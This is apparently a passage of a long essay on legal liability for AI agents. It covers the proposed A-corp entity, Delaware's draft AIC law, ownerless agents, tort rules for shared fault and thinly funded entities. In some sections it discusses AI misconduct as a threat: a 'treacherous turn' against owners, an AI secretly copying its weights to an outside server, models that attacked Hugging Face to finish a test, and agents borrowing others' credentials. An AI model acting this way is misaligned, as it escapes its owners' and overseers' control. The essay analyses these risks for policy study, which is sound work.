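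In their example, two Claude instances, one booking a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen, might cooperate or compete. Suppose the Istanbul instance holds the master key and the Copenhagen instance asks for a share of control. If the Istanbul instance hands over the key, the Copenhagen instance may spend the money on its own flight. No court would reverse the purchase, since the order from the A-corp would be legally valid.

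The Istanbul instance therefore starts by giving the Copenhagen instance a narrow token, such as one for researching car services to the airport. If the work is good, it may let the Copenhagen instance book the cheapest car, and later do more. The Copenhagen instance may accept these terms, and even give up on Copenhagen, because without an A-corp it cannot pay for anything. An AI with quite different goals could also work for the A-corp in return for permission to use some of the A-corp's computing power for its own purposes. Founders of ordinary companies similarly share control with people they trust and pay other people to work in the stockroom.

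Managers will sometimes misjudge other AIs, and Arbel and colleagues expect competition to correct this. If two AIs with opposed goals both have full control of an A-corp, each will hurry to spend its money before the other does. The A-corp then runs out of money, can't buy computing power and stops operating. Developers and users learn which models manage A-corps well. Over time, the A-corps that survive should be those that pursue coherent goals, and a fine on one of them would set back the goals of the AIs that run it.

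A court would then not have to decide whether two instances are one agent, because the AI with the key would already have made that judgment with its own resources at stake. This is the most original part of the proposal, but Arbel and colleagues support it by analogy with human companies, not with experiments on AIs that share control of money.

### What bankruptcy selects for

An A-corp can be coherent and solvent without obeying the law. Suppose it can gain 50,000 euros by fraud, with a one-in-five chance of a 100,000-euro fine. The fine costs it 20,000 euros on average, so the fraud is profitable, and A-corps that commit it will tend to outgrow honest ones. At those odds, only a fine above 250,000 euros would deter it, and an A-corp with 100,000 euros in assets could not pay that.

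Markovic (2026) reports in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* that Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre make a similar objection to companies run by machines. They argue that a human manager considering fraud has to weigh the risk of prison, while a company without human managers risks only a fine or dissolution. They add that such companies could move their assets to sister companies as soon as a regulator took action.

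Arbel and colleagues could reply that signed records would make fraud easier to detect. If the chance of a fine rose to four in five, the 100,000-euro fine would cost 80,000 euros on average and the fraud would no longer be profitable. But the good behaviour would then come from good enforcement. Competition between A-corps produces agents that a fine can influence, but the state must still set the fine high enough and catch the fraud.

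Selection also works by letting badly run A-corps go broke, and by then they have no money left to compensate the people they harmed. When a restaurant fails, most of the losses fall on people who chose to lend to it or supply it. An A-corp that flies delivery drones could injure many strangers before it fails, and its owner could register another one in the meantime.

The resource argument is weakest for an AI that wants something it can get soon. If an agent needs only one more hour of computing power to reach its goal, the prospect of a court judgment next year will not deter it, and it has good reason to spend the whole fund on that hour. The models that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were trying to finish a test. Other goals, such as ruining a competitor, might also be worth an A-corp's entire fund to the AI that runs it.

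The human owner also complicates the theory. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an owner whose goals differ from the AI's may take all the money out as dividends and close the A-corp. An AI that expects this has little reason to save. They suggest that the owner of a successful A-corp might instead let the AI spend some of the money on its own goals, as a kind of salary.

Owners also decide how many A-corps to create. The wholesaler could register one for all 200 purchasing agents or one for each, and would probably choose based more on tax and liability than on what the agents want. Arbel and colleagues doubt that A-corps would multiply, since registering and funding each one costs money and the telephone company AT&T has not set up millions of subsidiaries to deal with customers. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarises the opposite view,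 that AI entities would cost almost nothing to create.

### If an AI turns on its owners

Many AI safety researchers worry about a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and pursues harmful goals once it is strong enough to succeed. An A-corp might make this happen sooner by giving the AI money.

Arbel and colleagues reply that an AI with harmful goals would seek resources anyway, and that without A-corps it would do so in secret. Courts can see and confiscate an A-corp's property. An AI that can gain more lawfully has less to gain by rebelling. Other A-corps that profit from trade would have a reason to help stop one that attacked. Managers would also develop tools for catching disloyal sub-agents, which humans could also use to watch the managers.

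The point about secrecy is the strongest of these, because an AI that hides its money is harder to stop at any stage. The comparison between trading and rebelling is less reassuring, since an AI that grows more powerful may expect more from rebellion, which is what the researchers fear. Help from other A-corps depends on their having different goals, and if most of them ran on the same model, they might all rebel at once. Arbel and colleagues do not claim that A-corps alone would solve the problem.

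They also discuss an AI that secretly copies its weights to an outside server. They compare the copy to DNA in a test tube, which does nothing until someone gives it what it needs to grow. Companies that sell computing power would prefer to deal with an A-corp, because a court can enforce the contract. That preference would slow down a large model, which needs many expensive chips. It would do little about a small model that runs on a home computer, and a seller who is paid in advance has little need for a court to enforce the contract.

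### Who ends up with the money

If A-corps succeed, AIs may come to manage a large part of the economy. The historian Yuval Noah Harari warns that legal personality would give AI broad access to financial, economic and political systems. A reply on the CLS Blue Sky Blog is that AI agents are entering those systems anyway, and that registration and revocable credentials would restrain them.

Arbel and colleagues respond to the concern about inequality by arguing that without A-corps, the profits from automation may go to the few companies that develop AI. Governments could tax A-corps and share the money out. Such a tax might do less economic damage than a tax on wages, because people may work less when taxes rise, while an AI may not value leisure. Voters could also keep A-corps out of critical sectors, or let them grow only if they had a good record. They could also require developers to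 train models in different ways, so that AIs did not all have the same goals.

Humans own the A-corps, so the profits legally belong to humans. The more serious worry is control. The political remedies assume that voters will act while they still can. Leibo and colleagues compare an AI agent that has become essential to payments or a supply chain with a bank that is too big to fail. A court might be legally able to dissolve such an A-corp but afraid to do so.

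### Limited liability, then compulsory registration

Arbel and colleagues would give A-corp owners limited liability, for two reasons. First, the law can already hold owners liable if they order a wrongful act, build a dangerous system carelessly or mix the A-corp's money with their own. In most other cases, they argue, the owner could not realistically have prevented the harm, so making the owner pay would deter nobody. Second, limited liability would encourage people to register their agents. They are open to changing the rule, even to unlimited liability, if experience shows that owners should pay more.

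The first reason is incomplete, because liability can also deter owners who cannot make an agent any safer. If they had to pay for all the harm, they would have a reason to run fewer agents, keep them away from risky work or buy insurance. The victim also needs compensation, whether or not the payment deters anyone.

The second reason would no longer apply under their own plan, because they eventually want registration to be compulsory. Market pressure would bring in some agents, since a business that gives credit to an AI will want to know who is behind it. But people who never chose to deal with an AI, such as a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car, cannot check its credentials first. Some agents would falsely claim to belong to an A-corp. Some people who deal with agents, such as money launderers, prefer anonymity, and others would rather not check because it costs money.

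An agent doing significant business would have to be part of an A-corp, and businesses would have to check its credentials. A business that failed to check might share liability for any harm the agent caused. People could still buy things for themselves without new identification, but an AI buying on their behalf would need it. Arbel and colleagues suggest that a milder law could cover only fields such as finance, healthcare, driving and critical infrastructure.

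### Delaware's experiment

Delaware is considering a similar entity, the artificial intelligence company (AIC). In Fortune (2026), Delaware's secretary of state Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez and Norm Ai's John Nay support the proposal, arguing that a legal form creates "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". Patibanda-Sanchez would help run the scheme and Nay's company is helping to build it, a conflict of interest that The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* (2026) points out.

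The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft from June, would allow AICs only in a 30-month trial. To join, a company would have to prove that both it and the AIC have adequate capital, and swear that it can switch the agent off. The company would become the AIC's sole member. The Next Web reports that the company would lose its protection from the AIC's debts if it failed to fund the AIC or used it for fraud. According to Markovic, the draft has passed a legislative subcommittee.

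The draft requires more than the A-corp proposal in some respects. It defines records to include everything the agent receives as input or creates as output, and the member must let the state audit the relevant ones. Unlike a signature, these records could show what copy 41 had read before it promised the same money twice. The draft's capital requirement also addresses a problem that Arbel and colleagues leave mostly to the market and to judges.

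Delaware is less strict about human owners. The draft admits only organisations to the trial, and its definition of an organisation excludes individuals, although The Next Web describes the member as human or corporate. The application must name a human contact, but that person need not own anything. Hoel and Aguirre would require every company to have at least one identifiable human with real control over it. They admit they do not yet know how to stop people from taking money to play this role, and an A-corp's registered owner could also be a paid stand-in.

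### Agents with no owner

An A-corp must have a human owner, so an agent without one could not register. Lopez (2026) argues in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that holding companies liable does not deal with such agents either.

Seán Boddy of Harvard Law School and his co-authors sort AI agents into two groups, by analogy with dogs and wolves, and propose different rules for each, as outlined in Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026). An agent with an owner would carry a "digital collar", an identifier that shows what it can do and who is responsible for it. An agent with no identifiable owner could become a company itself. To use the open network, it would need assets or insurance to cover the harm it might do. Boddy and his co-authors think some agents would choose this to get network access, and call it "self-domestication".

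The collar serves much the same purpose as an A-corp's register entry, but it does not create a separate fund or limit what the owner owes. Incorporation for ownerless agents goes further than the A-corp, because no human would answer for the company. An insurer might supply some of the missing oversight, since it would want to examine the agent before covering it and could cancel the policy if the agent misbehaved. The plan depends on keeping unincorporated agents off the network. An agent has no need to incorporate if it can borrow a collared agent's credentials or find a provider that doesn't check them.

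The economist Tyler Cowen and Sonia Farrell Pearson of Harvard consider requiring "untethered" AI agents to hold capital. In Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026), Cowen calls an agent untethered if nobody can usefully trace its acts to an accountable person or institution. The owner may have died or be in North Korea. A long chain of agents may have created it, or it may belong to a shell company that is easy to identify but has no money. This definition is better for victims than one based only on whether the owner can be identified, because identifying a company with no money will not get them paid.

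### Whether lasting is enough

Leibo and colleagues also want a legal status for ownerless agents, but their argument starts from an agent's persistence, which they think makes it a plausible candidate for personhood. They imagine an AI that people trust to settle a certain kind of dispute. Its owner dies, and it stays useful for years until the AI or its environment changes and it begins to do harm. They argue that requiring every AI to have a human sponsor would not help, because sponsors can disappear.

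Persistence is a reasonable condition for a defendant, since a court needs something that will still exist at the trial. It isn't sufficient, because a spam filter may run for ten years and still not be worth suing. The persistence also may not have to come from the AI. An A-corp could consist entirely of instances that run for thirty seconds each, and its number, money and debts would still last. Leibo and colleagues look for agents that already persist, while Arbel and colleagues would give short-lived agents a lasting legal identity.

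If the owner of an A-corp dies, the A-corp passes to the heirs like any other company, and the register helps people find them. That would cover the agent that settles disputes, as long as its owner had registered it.

### Suing the A-corp behind the purchasing agents

Suppose all 200 purchasing agents belong to one A-corp, and the buyers show the supplier the false messages. Each message carries the A-corp's number because it came from the company mailbox and the mail provider had checked the sender's token. The supplier can therefore identify the defendant without knowing which copy wrote to the buyers. If the copy had used a free email account, the supplier would need other evidence linking the messages to the A-corp.

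Attribution is simple for signed messages. The A-corp can't blame the copy that wrote to the buyers or the one that misread the payment date, because in law both are the A-corp. The supplier may still have to prove that the A-corp was careless, because attribution only establishes whose act it was. As evidence, the supplier could point out that the A-corp had the correct payment date in its records.

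The 200 accounts now have a single owner and together could cover the supplier's loss. If other creditors have claims, or the wholesaler has taken most of the money out as dividends, the supplier will get less. It could then be worse off than under present law, which lets it claim the whole loss from the wholesaler. With limited liability, it could recover from the wholesaler only by showing that the wholesaler itself was at fault or by persuading a judge to pierce the corporate veil.

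The supplier can send the court papers to the wholesaler's address in the register. The managing AI can instruct a lawyer and settle the case. If the wholesaler and the AI disagree about a settlement, whoever holds the master key decides, which is a clearer rule than any in the Indian idol cases. But the wholesaler could presumably dismiss the manager and give the key to another AI.

A judgment for 400,000 euros would take everything the A-corp has. A manager that foresaw this would have had a reason to issue tokens that did not allow messages about other companies' finances. But if its only goal is to keep the wholesaler stocked, it loses little when the wholesaler opens a new A-corp the next day with the same model and instructions. Arbel and colleagues expect AIs to tend to develop goals about their own A-corp, because A-corps with such managers will do better. Until then, the law would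 need something like the probation that Leibo and colleagues suggest for new agents whose operator has already been penalized.

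## When no single unit can be picked out

With an A-corp, the supplier doesn't have to find out which of the 200 purchasing agents went wrong, because one company owns them all. This helps much less if the false report results from an exchange among the agents of three separate companies, none of which made an obvious mistake.

Suppose a freight firm's agent correctly records that a supplier has disputed a bill and not paid it. The firm is insured against customers who fail to pay, and the credit insurer's agent suspends the cover for this supplier until it has more information. Without cover, the freight agent starts asking the supplier to pay in advance. The insurer's agent takes this as fresh evidence of trouble and changes the supplier's rating to "probable insolvency". A wholesaler's purchasing agent sees the bad rating and the demand for advance payment, treats them as coming from independent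 sources, and warns other buyers that the supplier is insolvent. They cancel their orders, and the supplier loses 400,000 euros.

Each firm can show that it chose a good model, tested its agent and gave it sensible instructions. The supplier could sue all three today, but it would probably have to prove that at least one of them was careless.

### Sharing a loss among wrongdoers

Under joint and several liability, a claimant can collect the whole sum from any one of several wrongdoers, who can then recover the others' shares from them. If one wrongdoer is bankrupt, the others bear its share. Many American states now make each defendant pay only its own share in most cases, so the victim bears the loss when a defendant is bankrupt. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors assign fault when AI is involved, cites Oregon's compromise, which lets a judge spread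 an unpaid share among the other defendants, except those with a quarter of the fault or less.

Courts have also helped victims who cannot tell which wrongdoer hurt them. In *Summers v Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in the same direction and a pellet hit a third man in the eye. California's highest court held both liable unless one could prove that the pellet was not his.

The same court went further in *Sindell v Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell blamed her tumour on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and she could not find out which one had made her mother's pills. The court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Under this rule, known as market-share liability, each company would pay a percentage of her damages equal to its share of the market unless it proved that it had not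 made the pills. The court later confirmed that no company owes more than its own percentage, so a victim cannot recover the share of any company she has not sued.

These rules might help the supplier if the three firms had been careless and had then deleted their logs. They would help much less if nobody had been careless. Both hunters had been careless, and every DES company had sold a drug that Sindell said was defective, so the courts only had to decide how to divide liability among wrongdoers. Market shares are also a poor measure for AI agents. One company's DES was as dangerous as another's, but a freight agent and an insurer's agent do different jobs and have no common market.

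### Who answers for an assistant

In *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, Beckers and Teubner (2023) restate a scheme, first published as a book in 2021, for harm for which no human is to blame. Under this scheme, who pays depends on whether the AI works as an assistant, in a team with humans, or in a crowd of other systems. They reject a single rule for all AI. They also reject separate rules for each product, such as lawnmowers or surgical robots, because how victims fared would then depend on which industry had the better lobbyists.

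Beckers and Teubner's example of an assistant is K1, a computer that predicted share prices from the mood of investors online. The Hong Kong businessman Samathur Li lost more than 20 million dollars in one day in 2018 and sued the broker, Raffaele Costa, for 23 million. They argue that if Costa had done everything a careful broker should, current law would give Li nothing for K1's own bad decision.

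Under their rule, the user of an algorithm is liable for its acts as for those of a human assistant. The user must have delegated a task that required the algorithm to make its own decisions. The algorithm must have acted wrongfully, in a way that no programmer could foresee or explain, and its act must have breached a duty in contract or tort and caused the loss. If these conditions are met, the user pays, even if the loss is purely financial. Because even a careful adviser can lose money, Li would still have to show that K1's decision fell short of what Costa's contract required.

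The algorithm needs no money for this, and only enough legal personality for its mistake to count as a breach of the user's duty. The rule also removes a perverse incentive that *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes. If a principal's liability depends on control, companies can reduce their liability by controlling their AI less. The rule avoids this because Beckers and Teubner treat the AI's autonomy as a reason to hold the user liable.

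Critics object that this puts the entire risk on users, who did not build the algorithm. Beckers and Teubner reply that the user chose to delegate the task, and that the manufacturer remains liable for defects under product liability law. This reply is convincing for a broker or a wholesaler, but less so for a household whose agent does something its developer could not have foreseen.

### Who answers for a team

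Sometimes people and software work so closely together that nobody can say which of them made a decision. Beckers and Teubner give a fictional example based on the Panama Papers, an investigation in which journalists used software to sort a huge number of leaked documents. In their example, the journalists accuse an innocent company. The software worked as intended and the journalists checked its results carefully, but the combined process still went wrong.

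They propose treating the team as one enterprise, but only when the decision cannot be attributed to either the humans or the algorithm. The victim must prove that the team's decision was unlawful and caused the harm, but need not show who contributed what. The victim claims first from the software's producer or the company that coordinates the team. Whichever company pays can then recover part of the money from the other members, in proportion to how much each benefits from and controls the team.

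It may be hard to tell whom to sue. In the journalism example, Beckers and Teubner say it could be either the news organisation or the producer of the algorithm. *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme* (Beckers and Teubner 2024), a heavily revised German edition of the book, has a simpler rule. As Ochs (2025) explains in a review, the victim can claim from any member as a "one stop shop", and that member must pay first and recover the rest later. This is better for victims, but a small member could have to pay for a large company's project.

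In 2023 Beckers and Teubner preferred to treat the algorithm as one member of a network, and mentioned liability for the team itself only as a future possibility. In the German edition, they propose that legislators make such teams full legal persons, with the network rule applying until then. This would do little for a victim unless the team had its own assets.

### Who answers for a crowd

In May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing fake orders to mislead other traders' programs. Beckers and Teubner accept that such orders helped to trigger the crash, but attribute most of the damage to similar trading programs that reacted to one another faster than any human could intervene. Unlike the wholesaler's 200 agents, these programs had no common owner or task.

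Beckers and Teubner propose a fund to pay for such harm. A public agency would run the fund and collect regular contributions from the industry according to market share. After a disaster, the agency could also demand more from the companies best able to fix the problem, and order them to slow their systems down or switch them off. In financial markets, the regular contribution would be a small fee for market access.

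Investors could claim from the fund after a crash only if the interacting programs had broken a rule, because prices also fall for ordinary reasons. A court or agency would then have to decide what standard the programs must meet as a group when each has met its own. The crash is also an awkward example because Beckers and Teubner reserve the fund for machines that interact without human involvement, and Sarao was involved.

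Their model is the American Superfund of 1980, an imperfect precedent. The fund pays for cleaning up polluted land but does not compensate people made ill by the pollution. Congress also let the oil and chemical taxes that financed it lapse in 1995 and did not restore them until the 2020s.

The American fund for vaccine injuries is closer to what a victim of AI would need. Its money comes from a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease prevented, and claimants don't have to prove that the manufacturer did anything wrong. The government publishes a table of injuries that it presumes a vaccine caused if they appear soon enough after the injection. No such table exists for lost orders, though, and many struggling businesses could blame a crowd of agents for their losses.

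García-Micó, who reviewed the English edition favourably, points out that a worldwide fund would require international cooperation that is hard to achieve. Beckers and Teubner therefore suggest in the book that Europe start one and hope that other countries follow. Ochs finds the scheme coherent but its social theory selective, because the book treats technology as outside society when it discusses crowds but relies on a theory that denies this division when it discusses teams.

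The rules apply in order, which creates a more practical difficulty. A claimant can use the team rule only if the assistant rule does not fit, and the fund only if neither rule fits. A user who faces a large claim will therefore argue that the harm came from a crowd, and the victim may spend years working out whom to claim from.

### Dividing 400,000 euros

How much each firm pays towards the supplier's loss depends heavily on the rule. Suppose the wholesaler has 10 per cent of the market for agents that exchange credit information, the credit insurer 45, the freight firm 25 and other firms the remaining 20. If a court found all three firms careless, it would put 50 per cent of the fault on the wholesaler, 30 on the insurer and 20 on the freight firm. The insurer built the software and runs the platform on which the agents meet, so its share of benefit and control is 50 per cent, compared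 with 40 for the wholesaler and 10 for the freight firm.

The table gives the final cost to each party in thousands of euros, after any claims among the firms.

| Rule, and when it would apply | Wholesaler | Insurer | Freight firm | Other firms | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault liability, if nobody was careless | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| Joint and several liability, if all three were careless | 200 | 120 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
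| Market-share liability, if all three were careless and nobody can tell whose agent caused the loss | 40 | 180 | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Assistant rule, if the wholesaler's agent acted wrongfully | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Team rule, if the firms' staff had worked on the ratings with the agents | 160 | 200 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Fund, if only the agents' interaction was at fault | 40 | 180 | 100 | 80 | 0 |

The three firms pay the fund the same amount they would pay under market-share liability, but the rest of the industry also contributes, so the supplier recovers its full loss. In practice, the firms would have paid their contributions in advance, and a single claim would not change the amounts.

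If the freight firm went bankrupt, the supplier would lose another 100,000 euros under market-share liability. Under joint and several liability it would still recover the full 400,000, because the wholesaler and the insurer would cover the freight firm's 80,000. The fund would also pay in full if it had enough in reserve.

The assistant rule is the easiest for the supplier to use because the wholesaler's name is on the message. But it makes one firm pay for a loop that three agents created, and it gives the insurer no reason to stop its agent from treating the consequences of its own decisions as new information.

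### Looking for the human fault

In the method Mukherjee and Chang call "operational agency", a court treats the AI's behaviour as evidence about the people and companies behind it. They expect that courts using this method will often find somebody at fault.

In the court's graph, each arrow from one party to another would have a label, such as "design choice" or "user's instruction", and a weight of heavy, moderate or light. An AI agent can pass responsibility to others but cannot bear it itself. If a developer ranked speed above legal compliance and ignored its own system's warnings about copyright, its arrow would be heavy. A user who innocently asked for a market report would get a light arrow, but one who told the AI to get around a competitor's access controls would get a heavy one.

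Mukherjee and Chang apply the graph to RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US government accused RealPage of using confidential data from competing landlords to keep rents high, and of pressing landlords to follow its recommendations. The landlords could all leave the decision to the same software, so they did not have to agree on a price with each other. In November 2025 a court gave preliminary approval to settlements in which 27 landlords would pay 141.8 million dollars. The settlements do not prove the allegations, but they show that claimants can sometimes recover money from people over prices that software set.

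RealPage is a relatively easy case because one company designed the system at its centre. Mukherjee and Chang also cite an experiment in which separate pricing programs learned to charge high prices without communicating or being told to collude, so a graph of that experiment would have no central company to blame.

The supplier's case lies somewhere in between. Suppose the insurer's logs show that its agent considered whether the demand for advance payment was just a result of its own decision to suspend cover, and then raised the alarm anyway. The insurer's arrow would be heavy, because its system had identified the risk and the insurer had not required the agent to check. The supplier could use the logs to prove carelessness, though the court would still have to turn "heavy" into a percentage. But if warnings in the logs count against a company, it has a reason to build agents that record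 fewer of them, so courts would also need to treat missing records as evidence of carelessness.

If the logs contained no warning and reasonable tests would not have revealed the loop, Mukherjee and Chang would find nobody at fault. The supplier would then bear the whole loss unless a fund existed to cover it.

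## Thinly funded entities and shared defects

Even if a court holds an AI entity liable, the victim cannot collect more than the entity owns. Lawyers call a party "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay the damages it owes in full. The victim is then not fully compensated, and the party also has less reason to prevent the harm. The economist Steven Shavell analyzed this second effect in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). He observed that someone with 30,000 dollars will treat an accident that causes others 100,000 dollars in losses exactly like one that causes 30,000.

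### When a precaution is worth the money

Suppose a company's AI agent may cause harm of H euros in a given year. The chance is p without a certain precaution and q with it, and the precaution costs c. If the owner must pay for any harm regardless of fault, but can lose at most K, the owner takes the precaution only if

(p − q) × min(H, K) > c,

where min(H, K) is the smaller of the two amounts.

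Suppose a precaution costs 60,000 euros a year and cuts the annual chance of a 10 million euro harm from 2 to 1 per cent. It is worth its price, because it prevents an average of 100,000 euros of harm a year. An owner with 10 million euros at stake will pay for it, since it saves that owner the full 100,000 in expected damages, but an owner with 1 million at stake would save only 10,000 and will not. Only owners with more than 6 million at stake will take the precaution.

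Shavell found that fault liability works somewhat better, because a careful owner then owes nothing. In the example, taking the precaution removes the whole 2 per cent chance of having to pay, so it is worthwhile once the owner has a little over 3 million at stake. But the owner with 1 million still doesn't take it. Fault liability also requires a court to know which precautions a careful owner would take, and courts have little experience of AI agents.

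Thin funding also encourages people to run agents that do more harm than good. Without the precaution, the agent causes 200,000 euros of harm a year on average, but under strict liability the owner with 1 million expects to pay only 20,000 of it. That owner would run the agent for a profit of 30,000.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish this problem from the "disappearing defendant", whom nobody brings to court. Suppose victims can trace an agent to its owner only half the time. Even a rich owner then saves only 50,000 euros by taking the precaution, less than it costs. A register that always identified the owner would restore the incentive, and so would doubling the damages. Neither would make the precaution worthwhile for the owner with 1 million at stake, so the A-corp's register solves only one of the two problems.

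### 150 companies for 300 taxis

An owner can also choose how much to put at risk by dividing a business among several companies. William Carlton split his taxi business among ten companies, a modest example by New York standards, and John Walkovszky's claim against him failed in 1966 as a result.

In an earlier case, *Teller v. Clear Service Co*, a taxi had knocked down a 39-year-old woman on 42nd Street and fractured her pelvis. The company that owned the taxi offered her 3,500 dollars. It said it had only two cabs, worth 2,300 dollars each, and a bond that guaranteed an injured person 5,000 dollars, the legal minimum, so she could get 9,600 dollars at most. Judge Saul Street (1958) discovered that the main shareholders, the Ackerman family, had 300 cabs in 150 companies. Each cab had a city licence, called a medallion, worth about 17,000 dollars. Together, the cabs and medallions were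 worth nearly 5.8 million dollars, but a victim could not force the sale of a medallion to pay a judgment.

The Ackermans were typical. In 1937, New York's 8,424 fleet taxis belonged to 380 companies, about 22 per company. By 1958 the number of fleet taxis had fallen to 6,816, but they belonged to 2,120 companies, about three per company. Street accepted that some owners had split their fleets partly to pay less tax, but he thought most had done it mainly to avoid paying accident victims. He gave the woman's case priority and urged the legislature to require more insurance.

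When *Walkovszky v. Carlton* reached New York's highest court eight years later, the majority also left the problem to the legislature. Judge Keating dissented, arguing that the legislature had required a minimum amount of insurance so that victims would get at least something from owners who could afford no more, and had not meant to protect owners whose profits would have paid for more insurance. He would have made active shareholders personally liable if they gave a taxi company too little capital for accidents that were bound to happen. Owners whose companies could not afford more insurance, or had fallen on hard times, would not have been liable.

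Lenz and Newman (1967), in *Corporations—Stockholders' Personal Liability*, argued that the court should first have considered whether the ten companies were really one business. They also described a bankruptcy loophole that let an insolvent cab company shed the victim's judgment and keep its medallion.

An AI company's most valuable property might be just as hard for a victim to reach. It could be a licence to give financial advice, or a contract with a model developer that the company is not allowed to transfer.

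### Whether fees would prevent splitting

Arbel and colleagues expect cost and inconvenience to stop owners from giving every AI its own A-corp. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank, however, thinks new entities would be almost free. In the paper that Legal Theory Blog summarises, Zucca adds that owners keep most of the protection even if they put several agents in each entity.

How agents are grouped matters more than the price of a new entity. Suppose the wholesaler keeps its 200 purchasing agents and 400,000 euros in one company, and there is a 10 per cent chance each year that one of them causes a loss of 400,000 euros. The wholesaler expects to pay 40,000 euros a year. If it divides the agents and money evenly among ten companies, a victim can reach only 40,000 euros, and the expected payment falls to 4,000 euros a year. The nine extra companies save 36,000 euros a year, or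 4,000 each, which is probably more than it costs to maintain a small company run by software. Increasing the number to 200 companies would save only another 3,800 euros a year, or 20 for each of the 190 additional companies.

Fees may well stop the wholesaler from giving every agent its own company, as Arbel and colleagues predict. But ten companies are enough to remove nine-tenths of its expected liability. Splitting a business need not make it much harder to run. The Ackermans kept all 300 taxis in their own garages and apparently used the same mechanics and dispatchers for all of them. A single AI manager could likewise direct agents in ten companies.

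Requiring each company to hold a minimum amount of money deters splitting if the amount is fixed, but not if it is proportional to the number of agents. If every company must hold 2,000 euros per agent, the wholesaler needs 400,000 euros whether it has one company or ten. If every company must hold 400,000 euros whatever its size, splitting into ten would take 4 million, and the supplier would recover its whole loss. But a bakery with a single purchasing agent would also need 400,000 euros. Shavell makes this objection to minimum asset requirements in general. He imagines a chemical plant that could cause millions of dollars of damage but on average causes about 100,000. Requiring its owner to have 2 million would exclude people who would gladly pay the 100,000.

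Arbel and colleagues also want courts to make owners pay if an A-corp has too little capital, and to tolerate less evasion than they do now because AI entities are so easy to create. This would answer much of Zucca's criticism. It would also require New York's courts to go further than they did in *Walkovszky*, where thin funding alone was not enough to make the owner liable.

Delaware's AIC comes closer to Keating's rule because a member that underfunds it would lose limited liability, as Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez explain in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026). The Delaware General Assembly's draft also requires a separate application, fee and committee approval for each new use of an agent, so an owner would be unlikely to get hundreds of AICs approved unnoticed. Applicants must also describe the risks to people who never deal with the AIC, who are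 least able to protect themselves.

Even so, the proposal's main drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that it seeks to shield owners from liability for what the AI does. Jenkins (2026) reports in *Alternative Entities* that legislators will probably introduce the bill next year and that Ann Lipton, who writes on business law, questions whether it would provide that protection.

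### One flaw in a thousand companies

Combining one owner's companies would not help if the same flaw appears in AI entities with different owners. Suppose 1,000 such entities run on one model, and each has a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a loss of 100,000 euros. If the losses are independent, they average 1 million euros a year. In 99.5 per cent of years there are at most 19 losses, so a shared pool of 1.9 million euros covers them. Each entity contributes 1,900 euros instead of keeping 100,000 in reserve.

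Now suppose the model also has a hidden flaw, with a 0.4 per cent chance per year of making all 1,000 entities fail at once and causing 100 million euros in losses. The measurements of shared mistakes among models make such a flaw plausible, though they don't show how likely it is. Some insurance rules require enough capital to cover losses in 99.5 per cent of years, or all but the worst year in 200. The flaw would cause a failure only once in 250 years on average, so a pool of 2.1 million euros would still meet the standard. The flaw raises average yearly losses by 400,000 euros, or 40 per cent, but the required capital by only about a tenth. If the entities did all fail at once, victims would receive about two cents for every euro they lost.

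The pool also gives nobody much reason to look for the flaw. Suppose removing it would cost the developer 100,000 euros a year and prevent 400,000 euros of harm a year. The pool's members can lose only 2.1 million euros, so by Shavell's formula the repair is worth 0.4 per cent of that to them, or 8,400 euros. Zucca concludes that a solvency standard can give almost no reward for preventing rare, shared failures.

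### How much the developer should have at risk

Zucca compares the arrangement to securitisation, in which a bank makes loans, bundles them and sells investors the right to the repayments. The bank, called the originator, may lend carelessly because the investors will bear the losses. Investors with "senior" claims are paid first and lose money only after the junior investors have lost everything.

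In Zucca's comparison, the developer is the originator and the victims hold the senior claims. Victims can take the entities' money before the owners do, but they bear any losses that money doesn't cover. An investor who distrusts the loans can demand more interest or refuse to buy, but a victim, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, never had that choice.

Financial rules require the originator of a securitisation to keep at least 5 per cent of the risk. The table applies that figure and some alternatives to the 100 million euro flaw. The last column shows the most the developer would pay each year to remove the flaw if it considered only its own liability.

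| Rule | Entities pay (million euros) | Developer pays (million euros) | Victims bear (million euros) | Repair worth to developer (euros a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared pool only | 2.1 | 0 | 97.9 | 0 |
| Pool, and developer covers 5% of the shortfall | 2.1 | 4.9 | 93.0 | 19,600 |
| Pool, and developer covers the whole shortfall | 2.1 | 97.9 | 0 | 391,600 |
| Developer pays for all the harm | 0 | 100 | 0 | 400,000 |
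| Every entity holds 100,000 euros | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A developer that covers 5 per cent of the shortfall will not spend 100,000 euros on the repair. One that covers 30 per cent will, but it would still refuse a 350,000-euro repair that would also be worth making. Zucca therefore wants the developer to bear nearly all of the loss that deployers cannot pay. If outsiders cannot observe the developer's safety work, he wants the developer to bear the full harm, presumably because customers who cannot tell that a model is safer will not pay more for it.

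The last row shows that a rule can ensure victims are paid in full without giving the developer a direct reason to repair the model. The entities would have such a reason, but only the developer can change the weights, so the entities' owners would have to demand a safer model or switch to a rival's. They would also have to keep 100 million euros idle to cover average losses of 1.4 million a year.

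Zucca says developers currently bear only a small fraction of the harm their defects cause. This seems right for purely financial losses like the supplier's. It is less true of injuries in the European Union, where a victim can claim the whole loss from the maker of a defective component.

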